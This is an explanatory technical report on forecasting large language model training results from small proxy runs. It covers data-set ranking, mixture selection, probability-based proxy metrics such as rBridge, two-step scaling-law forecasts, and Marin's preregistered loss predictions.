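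The rank correlation between the small models and the tuned 774-million-parameter target was below 0.75 with the usual learning rates. Lowering the rates raised it above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model, and raised one kind's correlation with the 1-billion-parameter target above 0.95. Under the normal-distribution model in the previous section, going from 0.75 to 0.92 would raise decision accuracy from about 77 to 87 per cent and cut wrongly ordered pairs by more than 40 per cent.

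When a team trained the target model on only the few data sets that ranked highest in the small runs, its loss could be more than 0.25 higher than the best available if those runs had used the usual learning rates. With low learning rates, the gap was consistently smaller. The rankings also varied less between seeds and settled early. When the small runs were stopped after 27 per cent of their steps, their rankings still had a correlation above 0.95 with the target's.

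These results are consistent with the 80 per cent in DataDecide, since 77 per cent is close to it. But the DataDecide targets followed the same fixed rules for settings as the proxies, so the agreement between them may partly reflect the shared settings. Nobody knows how many of the 25 data sets would change rank if each target were tuned separately.

The low-rate method also depends heavily on the validation text, because at a low learning rate the ranking mostly reflects how closely the training text resembles it. Wang and colleagues measured loss mainly on the Pile, a mixed collection of writing and code, and ten of their 23 data sets were made from the Pile. Correlations also improved on nearly all of the separate subjects and benchmarks, but a developer whose validation text leaves out an important skill could still consistently choose the wrong data.

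### Choosing the proportions in a mixture

Developers often have to decide how much of each data source to use, and the possible mixtures are endless. DoReMi (2023) trains a small model and adjusts the proportions during training according to the model's loss on each source. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, explains that DoReMi then averages these proportions and uses the result to train the large model.

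RegMix (2024) trains hundreds of small models on different random mixtures. It fits a regression that predicts a model's score from its mixture, applies the regression to a large pool of untested mixtures, and chooses the one with the best predicted score. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that this closely follows an established statistical method for finding the best blend of ingredients. Both DoReMi and RegMix assume that a good mixture for a small model is also good for a large one.

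Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Olmix* while developing the mixing method for Olmo 3. They trained proxies of several sizes and 1-billion-parameter targets on the same mixtures. Proxies with 1 million parameters had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the targets, while those with 30 million reached about 0.90. This seemed to conflict with RegMix, which recommended 1-million-parameter models, but Chen and colleagues found in the public RegMix code that its models had closer to 15 million parameters, a size that also worked well in their own tests.

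Their method fits a separate formula for each benchmark task:

predicted loss on task i = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ · p)

Here p is the list of proportions, and cᵢ and Aᵢ are fitted constants. The number of small runs needed grows linearly with the number of sources, m, and Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1). For 24 sources, that means 75 runs of 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP each, or 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. This is about 7 per cent of the compute for one of their 1-billion-parameter target models, and about 1/25,000 of the compute for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

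The mixture with the best predicted score was not the best at full size. Chen and colleagues got better results by moving that mixture part of the way back towards the sources' natural proportions. This is an example of the regression to the mean described in the previous section.

In a later test with 64 data sources and a 1-billion-parameter model, methods that use small runs to choose the mixture improved results by about 12 per cent over the natural proportions. The best mixture matched the performance of the natural proportions in a third of the training steps.

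### When the best mixture depends on the length of training

Good text is often scarce, so a long training run has to repeat it. Suppose a developer has 120 million tokens of excellent text and wants it to make up 20 per cent of a 10-billion-token run. The model will train on the text about 17 times. In a test run one-sixteenth as long, with the same proportions, it will train on the text only about once. The test run can't show the harm from repetition, so a developer who relies on it will choose too much of the scarce text.

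Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, shrank the scarce data along with the training run, so that the model repeats each document as often as it would in the full run. A run one-sixteenth as long uses one-sixteenth of the scarce text, and the model still sees each document 17 times. They mixed Wikipedia articles with web text and looked for the share of web text that gave the lowest loss on held-out Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, ordinary short runs missed the best share by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, while short runs with matched repetition missed it by 0.10.

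The correction matters less if a team can train at several run lengths. Without matched repetition, a straight line through the results from two lengths missed by only 0.09, though those runs used 19 per cent of the target's tokens for each mixture. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, a single set of short runs did worse with matched repetition than without it. Zhou and colleagues also used the same model size for the short runs as for the target, so they did not test whether smaller models can serve as proxies.

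Two other studies found that the best data changes with scale. *InfoLaw* (2026) fitted a formula for the loss from different blends of a fixed supply of text. The formula predicts that small models and short runs do best with more high-quality text, while large models and long runs need more variety. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a strict quality filter gave the lower loss up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which a looser filter did better because it left more text. With about five times as much text, the looser filter did better only after 14 billion tokens, and with ten times the original amount it never did. A team that tested both filters on short runs with a small supply of text would have chosen the strict one, which would have been the wrong choice for its full run.

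### Larger models and later training

The target models in these controlled experiments are small. The DataDecide target used only about 50 times the compute of its 150-million-parameter proxy. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1,500 times the compute of that target, and the largest developers have far bigger budgets than the Olmo team. None of these experiments measures how many pairs of data sets would change order between the DataDecide target and a model as large as Olmo 3.

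There is less evidence from larger models. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a hand-tuned mixture in the late phase of training a 16-billion-parameter model. We can't tell from one comparison how often such choices are right. The proxy was also half the size of the target, so it needed far more compute relative to the target than the proxies in DataDecide did.

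*Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) questions whether very small models can guide choices about harder skills such as mathematics and programming, because these models haven't trained enough to learn those skills. It notes that many teams pay to train medium-sized proxies instead. The small models in DataDecide failed to guide choices about mathematics, which supports this concern, but they succeeded for programming when scored by probability.

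Nearly all of these experiments also stop before post-training, which could change which data set gives the best finished model. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) is a rare test of data for a later stage. It used selections of example answers to fine-tune models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the rankings of the selections at the two sizes had a correlation of 0.82. The selections came from both strong and weak searches, so their wide range of quality may have raised the correlation. The test also compares only fine-tuning data, so it doesn't show whether the pretraining data chosen in a small run would still be best after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

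## Scoring a small model by the probabilities it gives to expert answers

A small model fails almost every problem on a hard test, so its accuracy is close to zero whether its training data were good or bad. The probability it gives to correct solutions can still distinguish good training data from bad, as it did for two programming benchmarks in DataDecide.

### Two models that both score zero

Suppose every problem on a test has a ten-token solution, and an answer earns a point only if all ten tokens are right. Model A gives each correct token a probability of 0.1, and model B gives each one 0.3. If the models answer by sampling, A will produce the solution to a problem about once in 10 billion attempts and B about six times in a million. On a test of 500 problems, both would almost certainly score zero. But the average loss per token on the correct solutions is 2.30 for A and 1.20 for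 B, so B is clearly ahead.

Suppose the probability per token, p, rises as models grow or train for longer. The chance of a complete ten-token solution is p¹⁰, which is 0.1 per cent at p = 0.5, 11 per cent at 0.8 and 35 per cent at 0.9. The score stays near zero for most of the improvement and then climbs quickly. Researchers use the term "emergent" for abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Patel and colleagues recount a 2023 argument that most of the suddenness disappears under continuous scoring.

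*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) measured this delay in very small transformers. The log-probability of the correct answer got halfway to its final value 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached a steady 50 per cent. At that halfway point, the models typically answered no more than 15 per cent of questions correctly. A rising probability can therefore show that a model is learning a task long before it can do it.

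Multiple-choice tests have the same problem, because a model gets no credit until it ranks the correct option first. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of scoring 26 models with 2 billion parameters. They looked for scores that rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models in a stable order. The probability of the correct answer did better than accuracy on these models, but accuracy became competitive for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

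The choice of metric can change which data set scores best. Two scoring methods agreed on which model was better in only 3 of the 15 pairs among six Norwegian models trained on different text. The methods also differed in how they presented the questions and averaged the results, so the metric wasn't the only cause of the disagreement.

### Bits per byte

A long answer has a lower total probability than a short one, and different models split the same text into different tokens. Developers therefore often divide by the length of the answer in bytes:

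bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer) / bytes in the answer

If the ten-token solution above is 40 bytes long, model A scores 0.83 and model B scores 0.43, where lower is better. Ettinger and colleagues used this measure to evaluate the small models used to develop Olmo 3, with the correct or human-written answers taken from their main benchmarks.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte. Decision accuracy when using 150-million-parameter models to predict 1-billion-parameter ones improved on 90 per cent of the benchmarks, and the error of scaling-law forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model fell on 73 per cent. The largest gains were on tasks that small models couldn't do at all, mainly those that require a model to write its answer instead of picking one.

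Answers with higher probability aren't always more likely to be correct, though. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) examined answers that an 8-billion-parameter model had written itself. Those with higher probability were much more often correct on a set of mathematics problems, but less often correct on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. A developer would want to check the relationship on the task at hand before relying on it.

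### How rBridge scores a model

The result also depends on which text the small model predicts. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* that a benchmark's own answers are often a poor choice. Where those answers differed from ordinary training text, a 1-billion-parameter model's loss on them was at least as noisy as its accuracy. An earlier method had the same weakness because it included stock phrases such as "I hope it is correct", which rarely occur in training text.

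Koh and colleagues' method, rBridge, starts by asking a stronger model (they used GPT-4o) to solve each problem and write its reasoning separately from its final answer. They kept only the reasoning, called a trace, and recorded the probability GPT-4o had given to each token it wrote. They then computed the small model's loss on every token of the trace. This loss was about 75 per cent lower than on the benchmarks' own answers, which suggests that the traces are closer to the text the small model trained on.

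The last step gives more weight to tokens that the stronger model was confident about:

score = (1/n) Σ wᵢ × (−log pᵢ)

wᵢ = (cᵢ − c_min) / (c_max − c_min)

Here n is the number of tokens in the trace, pᵢ is the small model's probability for token i, and cᵢ is the probability from the stronger model, GPT-4o. The weights run from 0 for the token with the lowest GPT-4o probability to 1 for the token with the highest. If GPT-4o's probabilities for three tokens are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, their weights are 0, 0.8 and 1. When the two models split words into tokens differently, rBridge assigns GPT-4o's probabilities to individual letters and averages them within each of the small model's tokens.

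Koh and colleagues hypothesize that the tokens to which GPT-4o gives high probability usually matter for solving the problem, such as those in the key step of a calculation. GPT-4o should give lower probability to tokens that number steps or break lines, because it could have formatted its answer in many other ways.

### How well rBridge predicts larger models

Koh and colleagues first used rBridge to rank the 25 data sets in DataDecide, with proxy models of 3.7 to 98 million parameters. rBridge ordered 80.8 per cent of pairs correctly, and it needed 100 to 733 times less compute than the best of five other measures to reach the same decision accuracy. The proxy that used the least compute had 3.7 million parameters and was trained on 87 million tokens. With that proxy, accuracy and the probability of the correct option relative to the others each ordered about half the pairs correctly, no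 better than guessing.

The ranking test used ARC Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, and CommonsenseQA. Koh and colleagues left out difficult mathematics because even the target models' scores on it were too noisy. The test therefore doesn't show that rBridge can choose data for hard reasoning.

For harder benchmarks, they trained models with 1, 13 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them every 250 billion tokens, up to 3.75 trillion. They fitted a curve from the 1-billion-parameter model's score to the larger model's accuracy on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and programming. R² is the share of the variation in the larger model's accuracy that the curve explains, and the error is measured on points left out of the fit.

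| Measure on the 1-billion-parameter model | Average R² at 13 billion | Average error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 3.7 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 0.49 | 5.2 |
| Loss on the reasoning trace | 0.87 | 1.46 |
| rBridge (trace plus weighting) | 0.87 | 1.38 |

Nearly all of the improvement here comes from replacing the benchmark's answers with a reasoning trace, not from the weighting. With the 32-billion-parameter target, rBridge had an R² of 0.83 and an error of 1.5 points, and it did about as well when the 13-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned first. Its predictions were also better than those based on the accuracy of proxy models 7 to 13 times larger.

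These correlations probably overstate how useful rBridge is for choosing between data sets. All the points for a benchmark come from one data set, and both models improve as they see more of it. Even the number of training tokens would have correlated with the larger model's accuracy, but the comparison doesn't include it. Most of the points left out of the fit lay between points that were in it, so the errors are weak evidence of how well rBridge predicts beyond the range it was fitted on.

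A test with a second data set avoids part of this problem. Koh and colleagues used curves fitted on the first data set to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the second. For this, they needed only a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the new data. On four of five benchmarks, the predictions were off by between 0.04 and 1.4 points. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted score was 54.3 per cent and the actual score was 44.6. The predicted scores still ranked the two data sets correctly on all five benchmarks, including MATH500, the only one where the second data set was better. But the test covered only one pair of data sets, and benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together.

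Generating the traces cost less than $10 per benchmark. Koh and colleagues suggest using models with fewer than 100 million parameters to discard weak data sets and 1-billion-parameter models to choose among the rest.

### Eighty proxies from one forward pass

rBridge needs the stronger model's probabilities, which human experts can't supply and some companies don't publish. The method of Patel and colleagues needs only the text of an expert solution. They put this text through the candidate model in a single forward pass, meaning that the model processes it once and generates nothing. At every token, they record ten measures:

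| Measure | What it records at each token |
|---|---|
| Loss | −log of the probability given to the expert's token |
| Top-k accuracy, for k = 1, 2, 3 and 5 (four measures) | Whether the expert's token is among the model's k most likely tokens |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens |
| Rank | The place of the expert's token in the model's ordering |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank |
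| Margin | The highest probability minus the probability of the expert's token |
| Wrong-confidence | The highest probability if it belongs to a different token, otherwise 0 |

They then average each measure over the tokens in eight ways. One gives all tokens equal weight. Others weight a token by the probability the model gave it, by the model's entropy at that point, or by how common the token is in the expert solutions, and each of these three has an opposite version that uses one minus the quantity. The last favours tokens whose loss is near the average for the solution. Ten measures and eight weightings make 80 proxies:

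Φ = s × Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ

Here mₜ is the measure at token t, wₜ is its weight, and s is +1 or −1, chosen so that a higher Φ should mean a better model. The proxy for a benchmark is the average of Φ over its problems.

Suppose a model's first choice matches the expert at two tokens where its entropy is 0.1, but not at a third token where its entropy is 0.6. Its top-1 accuracy is 0.67 with equal weights. With entropy weights, it is (0.1 + 0.1)/0.8 = 0.25, because the one difficult token counts for more than the two easy ones together.

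Patel and colleagues used only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, which predicted better than the whole text. Computing the proxies took less than five minutes per evaluation. Generating answers to a benchmark of 100 problems took about two hours, and they did this five times to get a steadier score.

### Ranking 18 models on six benchmarks

The first experiment ranked 18 released models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The six benchmarks covered competition mathematics, competitive programming, graduate-level science and professional knowledge. Three strong open models wrote the expert solutions.

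Patel and colleagues first looked for the best proxy with hindsight, using every model's score on every benchmark. The best of the 80 proxies was top-1 accuracy with more weight on rare tokens. Its rank correlation with the true scores averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 across the benchmarks. The best combination of three reached 0.88.

A developer who already had all those scores wouldn't need a proxy. There are also 82,160 ways to choose three proxies from 80, even before varying the coefficients, so some combination was likely to fit 18 models well by luck. Patel and colleagues therefore held out two benchmarks at a time, used 60 per cent of the models to choose or fit the proxy on the other four, and tested it on the held-out pair. They repeated this for all 15 pairs of benchmarks and 20 random selections of models.

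| Proxy | Chosen with hindsight | Tested on held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | – | 0.36 |
| rBridge | – | 0.33 |
| Best single proxy | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Combination of three | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Weighted combination of all 80 | – | 0.81 |

The correlations of the single proxy and the combination of three both fell by about 0.1 on held-out benchmarks, so the gap between them hardly changed. Under the normal-distribution model described earlier, increasing the correlation from 0.54 to 0.78 would raise decision accuracy from about 68 to 78 per cent. Adding the other 77 proxies would raise it only to about 80. The gain comes entirely from measuring the same solutions in more ways, without any new problems.

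The three proxies chosen with hindsight suggest why a combination helps. Two measure the model's uncertainty and confidence at different kinds of token. The third is top-5 accuracy with more weight on common tokens, and it has a negative coefficient. Nearly all models predict common words well, so subtracting it may leave a clearer measure of how a model handles the difficult steps. Patel and colleagues caution that the selected proxies don't explain why the method works.

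The low figure for rBridge doesn't contradict its earlier results. Patel and colleagues used their own implementation of the method to compare finished models from six families, whereas Koh and colleagues designed it for small models at the start of development.

The 0.81 is also only partly a forecast, because the final ranking included the models from the fitting stage and only the benchmarks were entirely new. A model that does well on four reasoning tests will probably do well on two more, but the comparison doesn't include a ranking by average score on those four. It also doesn't include a ranking by size, although the largest model had more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. When Patel and colleagues fitted the combination on a single benchmark, its correlation on the other five fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models they used.

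### Ranking 25 data sets with tiny models

In the second experiment, Patel and colleagues returned to the 25 data sets in DataDecide, using expert solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their best proxy ordered more than 85 per cent of pairs correctly using a model with 4 million parameters and about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Matching that accuracy with benchmark scores required more than a tenth of the target's compute, roughly 10,000 times as much.

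Testing 25 data sets with proxy runs that each use a tenth of the target's compute would take as much compute as two and a half full runs. Training 25 models with 4 million parameters each would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in total, or 50 cents' worth of chip time at the rate assumed earlier. At that price a team could compare thousands of data sets, but doing so would bring the risk of over-optimisation described earlier.

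The best proxy here was top-5 accuracy weighted towards common tokens, the same measure that had a negative coefficient in the hindsight combination for ranking models, so a proxy that works for one decision may not work for another. Patel and colleagues appear to have picked this proxy from the 80 after comparing them with the true ranking, which makes the 85 per cent closer to a hindsight figure than to a cross-validated one. The benchmarks were again fairly easy multiple-choice tests.

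### Forecasting the end of a training run

In the third experiment, Patel and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through training. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. They chose each benchmark's proxy by how well it extrapolated within the early checkpoints, without using the final result.

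Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the new proxies had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. They had the smallest error on five of the ten. On HellaSwag they missed by 0.3 points, while the other two curves missed by about 10. On OpenBookQA, however, they missed by 6.9 points, and the compute curve was almost exactly right. Some of these successes and failures are probably luck, because there was only one training run and one final score per benchmark.

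*Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be* (Patel, 2026) acknowledges that this method also needs some accuracy scores from early checkpoints. If those checkpoints all score zero, there is no curve to fit. For the harder reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated only the proxies, over about four times the compute, with an average error of 3 per cent of each proxy's range. A developer would then know that the proxy was going to rise, but not what accuracy score the finished model would get.

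### Dependence on the expert

Both methods need good solutions to the target problems. Neither team removed solutions that reached a wrong answer, and Koh and colleagues found in early tests that removing them made little difference. It is unknown how much worse the predictions would be with much weaker experts. For a model meant to surpass all existing ones, no stronger model can write the solutions, so people would have to write or check them. The candidates in these experiments were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, well below the frontier.

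An expert solution is also one of many correct ones, so a model that would solve the problem differently may give the expert's steps a low probability. A model that has learned the expert's style may give them a high probability even if it can't solve the problem. Half of the 18 models that Patel and colleagues ranked were built on Qwen3, and one of the three experts came from Qwen3's developer, so similar style could have raised those models' proxy scores. When data sets are compared, one that contains text written by the expert model could score higher for the same reason.

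Patel and colleagues didn't test open-ended writing, long documents or agents that use tools over many steps. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the idea to coding agents. It ranked ten base models by the probability each gave to the decisive action in an expert's work, and this ranking almost exactly matched the ranking by their scores after post-training.

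## Forecasting a large run from a series of small ones

Accuracy on a test may hardly change until models are fairly large, so researchers usually forecast a score by extending a scaling law to predict the loss, then converting that loss into a score.

### Two curves, one after the other

The loss in the middle is usually the task loss, which is the bits per byte a model needs for the test's correct answers. In the first step, researchers take the scaling law for ordinary loss, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, and fit new constants for each test, so that L is now the task loss. In the second step, they turn task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve like the one in DataDecide:

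accuracy = g + h / (1 + e^(s(L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing, and h is the difference between g and the best possible score. L₀ is the task loss at which a model scores g + h/2, and s sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a four-option test has g = 0.25, h = 0.75, L₀ = 0.8 and s = 10. Two small models with task losses of 1.2 and 1.0 would score about 26 and 34 per cent. If the first curve predicts a task loss of 0.8 for the large model, the second curve predicts a score of 62.5 per cent. A straight line through the two small models' scores would predict about 42 per cent.

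The small models have to get far enough along the S-curve for this to work. If they all score around 26 per cent, many different curves fit them equally well, and the team can't tell where the steep part begins.

### What a ladder of small models can predict

Bhagia and colleagues tested the method on two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. They also trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with the same architecture and data mix. The ladder had four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and they trained a separate model of each size at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter.

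The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3.2 per cent of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter model. At the chip price assumed earlier, that is about $12,000, compared with $360,000 for the target. The same ladder was used to forecast the larger target, so it cost less than 1 per cent as much as the two targets combined.

The forecast of the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score began with a scaling law fitted to the task losses of the 16 finished small models, each averaged over the last five checkpoints to reduce noise. The S-curve, which converts task loss into accuracy, could be fitted to about 1,400 checkpoints, because partly trained models fell on roughly the same curve as finished ones. The scaling law's prediction of the target's task loss was off by 1.3 per cent. Given the true task loss, the S-curve's prediction of accuracy would have been off by only 0.3 per cent. The two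 steps together gave an error of 1.3 per cent of the score, which is less than one point.

Other tests went less well. The table gives errors for the 7-billion-parameter model as a percentage of the true value.

| Test | Error in task loss | Error in accuracy, given the true task loss | Error in accuracy, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
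| SocialIQA | 4.3 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| ARC Easy | 13.3 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3 | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0 | 7.6 | 16.9 |

The errors in the two steps can cancel, as they did on SocialIQA, or add up, as they did on ARC Challenge. Across the eight tests, the forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger one. On four tests, they were within 2 points for both targets.

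The scores also differ somewhat from the ones developers usually publish. Bhagia and colleagues counted the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. In the more common format, the model sees all the options and replies with a letter. Models only learn to do this once they have several billion parameters, so a ladder that stops at 1.3 billion provides little to extrapolate from in that format.

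To identify in advance which forecasts to distrust, Bhagia and colleagues suggest measuring how much the task loss varies over the last ten checkpoints of the largest small model. Across ten tests, including two they left out of the main comparison because they were noisy, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the S-curve. But most of that correlation comes from one test, WinoGrande, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Among the other nine, the correlation is about 0.33, so the check may catch very noisy tests but be of little use for the rest.

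They also chose task loss partly with hindsight. Ordinary loss on web text gave better forecasts than task loss for OpenBookQA and the two ARC tests, but worse ones for MMLU. They learned this by comparing the forecasts with the targets' true scores, which a team planning a new run wouldn't have.

### Forecasts made before the run had finished

Advance forecasts avoid that problem, because nobody can adjust the method to fit the answer. OpenAI reported two for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from runs that used at most a thousandth. Both forecasts were close. However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and it didn't publish the model's size or compute, so outsiders can't repeat the fit.

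Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3 in 2024. According to Bhagia and colleagues, the company predicted the loss on correct answers from training compute, and then accuracy from that loss, for a single benchmark, ARC Challenge. Meta reported that the forecast slightly underestimated its largest model's accuracy. One benchmark is too few to show how often the method works, especially as ARC Challenge was the hardest of the eight benchmarks to forecast with the ladder.

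Marin, an open project that began at Stanford in 2024 and now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena, publicly registers a forecast before each big run and lets anyone watch the loss as training proceeds. Its Delphi suite (2026) contains models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP, and the team used the smaller ones to forecast the loss of the largest. Marin's *About Delphi* lists the largest model at 25 billion parameters and 628 billion training tokens. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models, the forecast came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

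The scaling law from the first section shows roughly how precise this is. The 7-billion-parameter model in that example had a loss of 2.06, and doubling its compute would lower the loss by about 0.028. An error of 0.2 per cent in the loss is 0.004, about as much as the loss would change if the compute differed by 10 per cent.

The factor of 300 describes how far the team extrapolated, not how much compute it saved. *Meta Models* (2026), an outside analysis of the Delphi data, counts 81 small runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The target run used 333 times the compute of the largest of these. Together, the 81 runs used more than a three-hundredth of the target run's compute, but no more than about a quarter.

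*Meta Models* also compares the team's forecasts with seven larger runs, three at 10²¹ FLOP, three at 10²² and the one at 10²³. The forecasts missed the actual loss by 0.0182 on average. The 0.2 per cent error on the largest run is at most 0.006 if that run's final loss was below 3. Assuming both figures refer to the same measure of loss, the other six forecasts must then have missed by about 0.02 on average. The forecast for the largest run would then be one of the most accurate, probably partly by luck.

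Marin also used a version of the two-step method to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOP score close to chance on these benchmarks, so the team couldn't fit an S-curve to its own small runs. It fitted the curve to models from elsewhere instead and used the Delphi runs only for the first step. Marin's model pages give no error for these three forecasts, and the 0.2 per cent figure applies only to loss.

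### Forecasts for mixture-of-experts models

Marin's later runs are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. Compute depends on these active parameters. The first such run trained a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and took about 10²³ FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast as a loss of 2.252 and reports that the actual loss was lower. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the result within 1 per cent of the forecast. Together, these imply a final loss between about 2.23 and 2.25.

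A second run, Snowball, had 67 billion parameters, of which only 2 billion were active, and trained on 10 trillion tokens. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Snowball also finished within 1 per cent of its target. Neither run had a loss spike (a sudden jump in loss during training).

In the example above, an error of 1 per cent corresponds to misjudging the compute by about 65 per cent. Hall says that the design of the 129-billion-parameter model gave a 6.7-fold theoretical speedup over Delphi's. The forecast was easily precise enough to confirm a gain of that size, but it couldn't have confirmed a 20 per cent change. Many of the design choices developers argue about have smaller effects than that.

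The largest run so far had 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and finished on 5 November 2026 after training on 18 trillion tokens. Training used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The team had used runs 300 times smaller to register a predicted score on Paloma, which measures loss on text from many sources. About two weeks into training, Hall wrote that the run was matching the predictions.

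This run is a less clean test than the earlier ones. Open Athena's announcement, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), said that the team would keep improving the model during training, so the forecast was a lower bound on its performance. The team later changed the data mix and twice lengthened the passages the model trained on. A result better than the forecast could therefore come from the improvements, an error in the scaling law, or both.

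### Keeping the recipe the same

A scaling law describes models that differ only in size and data, but in practice a developer can't keep everything else fixed, because a learning rate that suits a small model may be far too high for a large one. The developer can instead fix the rule for choosing the learning rate. Delphi's rule includes a factor of (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, with 628 billion tokens, this factor alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth.

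For the 535-billion-parameter model, Dial used a fitted formula:

learning rate = 0.0876 × tokens^−0.346 × width^−0.345 × √(tokens per batch)

Width is the number of values the network uses to represent each token. Doubling either the training tokens or the width lowers the learning rate by about 21 per cent. This learning rate applies to a few parts of the network, and most parameters use one 13/3 times as high. If the small runs used well-chosen learning rates and the large run didn't, the large run's loss would end above the curve, however well the team had fitted it.

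The large run also has to avoid problems that never appeared in the small ones. The team launched Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model with improvised settings and had to repair loss spikes partway through. Before the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial's team spent a month training on the new hardware to look for unexpected faults. In about one run in ten, a faulty calculation occasionally made the parameters of the output layer collapse. Another fault depended on the learning rate of the layer that turns tokens into numbers. At the planned rate, the largest spike in that layer's gradient (which determines how training adjusts the parameters) was about 6 times the median. It was about 60 times the median when the rate was 20% higher, and about 700 times when the rate was 40% higher.

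A third problem appeared only when models were trained for much longer than the compute-optimal amount. Without a small penalty on the size of the model's outputs, the loss diverged. A series of short runs would not have revealed this, and the fitted curve would have looked equally good with or without the penalty.

### Choosing small runs that pin down the curve

Many teams train every small model on the same number of tokens per parameter, usually about 20. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why this is a mistake. If D = kN in every run, the scaling law becomes

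L = E + A/N^a + (B/k^b)/N^b

The exponents a and b tend to be nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the last two terms merge into (A + B/k^a)/N^a, and we can estimate only the sum A + B/k^a from the runs. Raising A and lowering B, or the reverse, fits the runs equally well if that sum stays the same.

If both exponents are 0.35 and k is 20, one fit might give A = 480 and B = 2,000, and another A = 830 and B = 1,000. Under either fit, the two terms add 0.42 to the predicted loss of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. But developers often train for far longer. At 340 tokens per parameter, the terms add 0.26 under the first fit and 0.34 under the second. That gap is nearly three times the gain from doubling the compute in the earlier example, and no number of runs at 20 tokens per parameter would show which fit was right. Bhagia and colleagues avoid this problem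 by training each model size in their ladder on four different amounts of data.

The floor, E, is also hard to estimate. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains that a power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A floor bends that line, but the small runs may lie where the bend is barely visible. For example, two curves with floors of 1.7 and 1.9 can both give a loss of 3.20 at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and 2.48 at 3 × 10²⁰. Between those two points they differ by at most 0.014, which random variation between runs could easily hide. At 10²³ FLOP their predicted losses are 2.04 and 2.11, a difference of more than 3 per cent.

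Leaving the floor out doesn't solve the problem. In *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, which fits curves to a later phase of training, a fit without a floor predicted too low a loss at large compute. When readers drop the largest of the small runs from the same analysis, the forecasts for the bigger runs get worse. Adding one run at the large end of the series may help more than adding a few at the small end, because the largest run is nearest to the target and shows most of the curve's bend.

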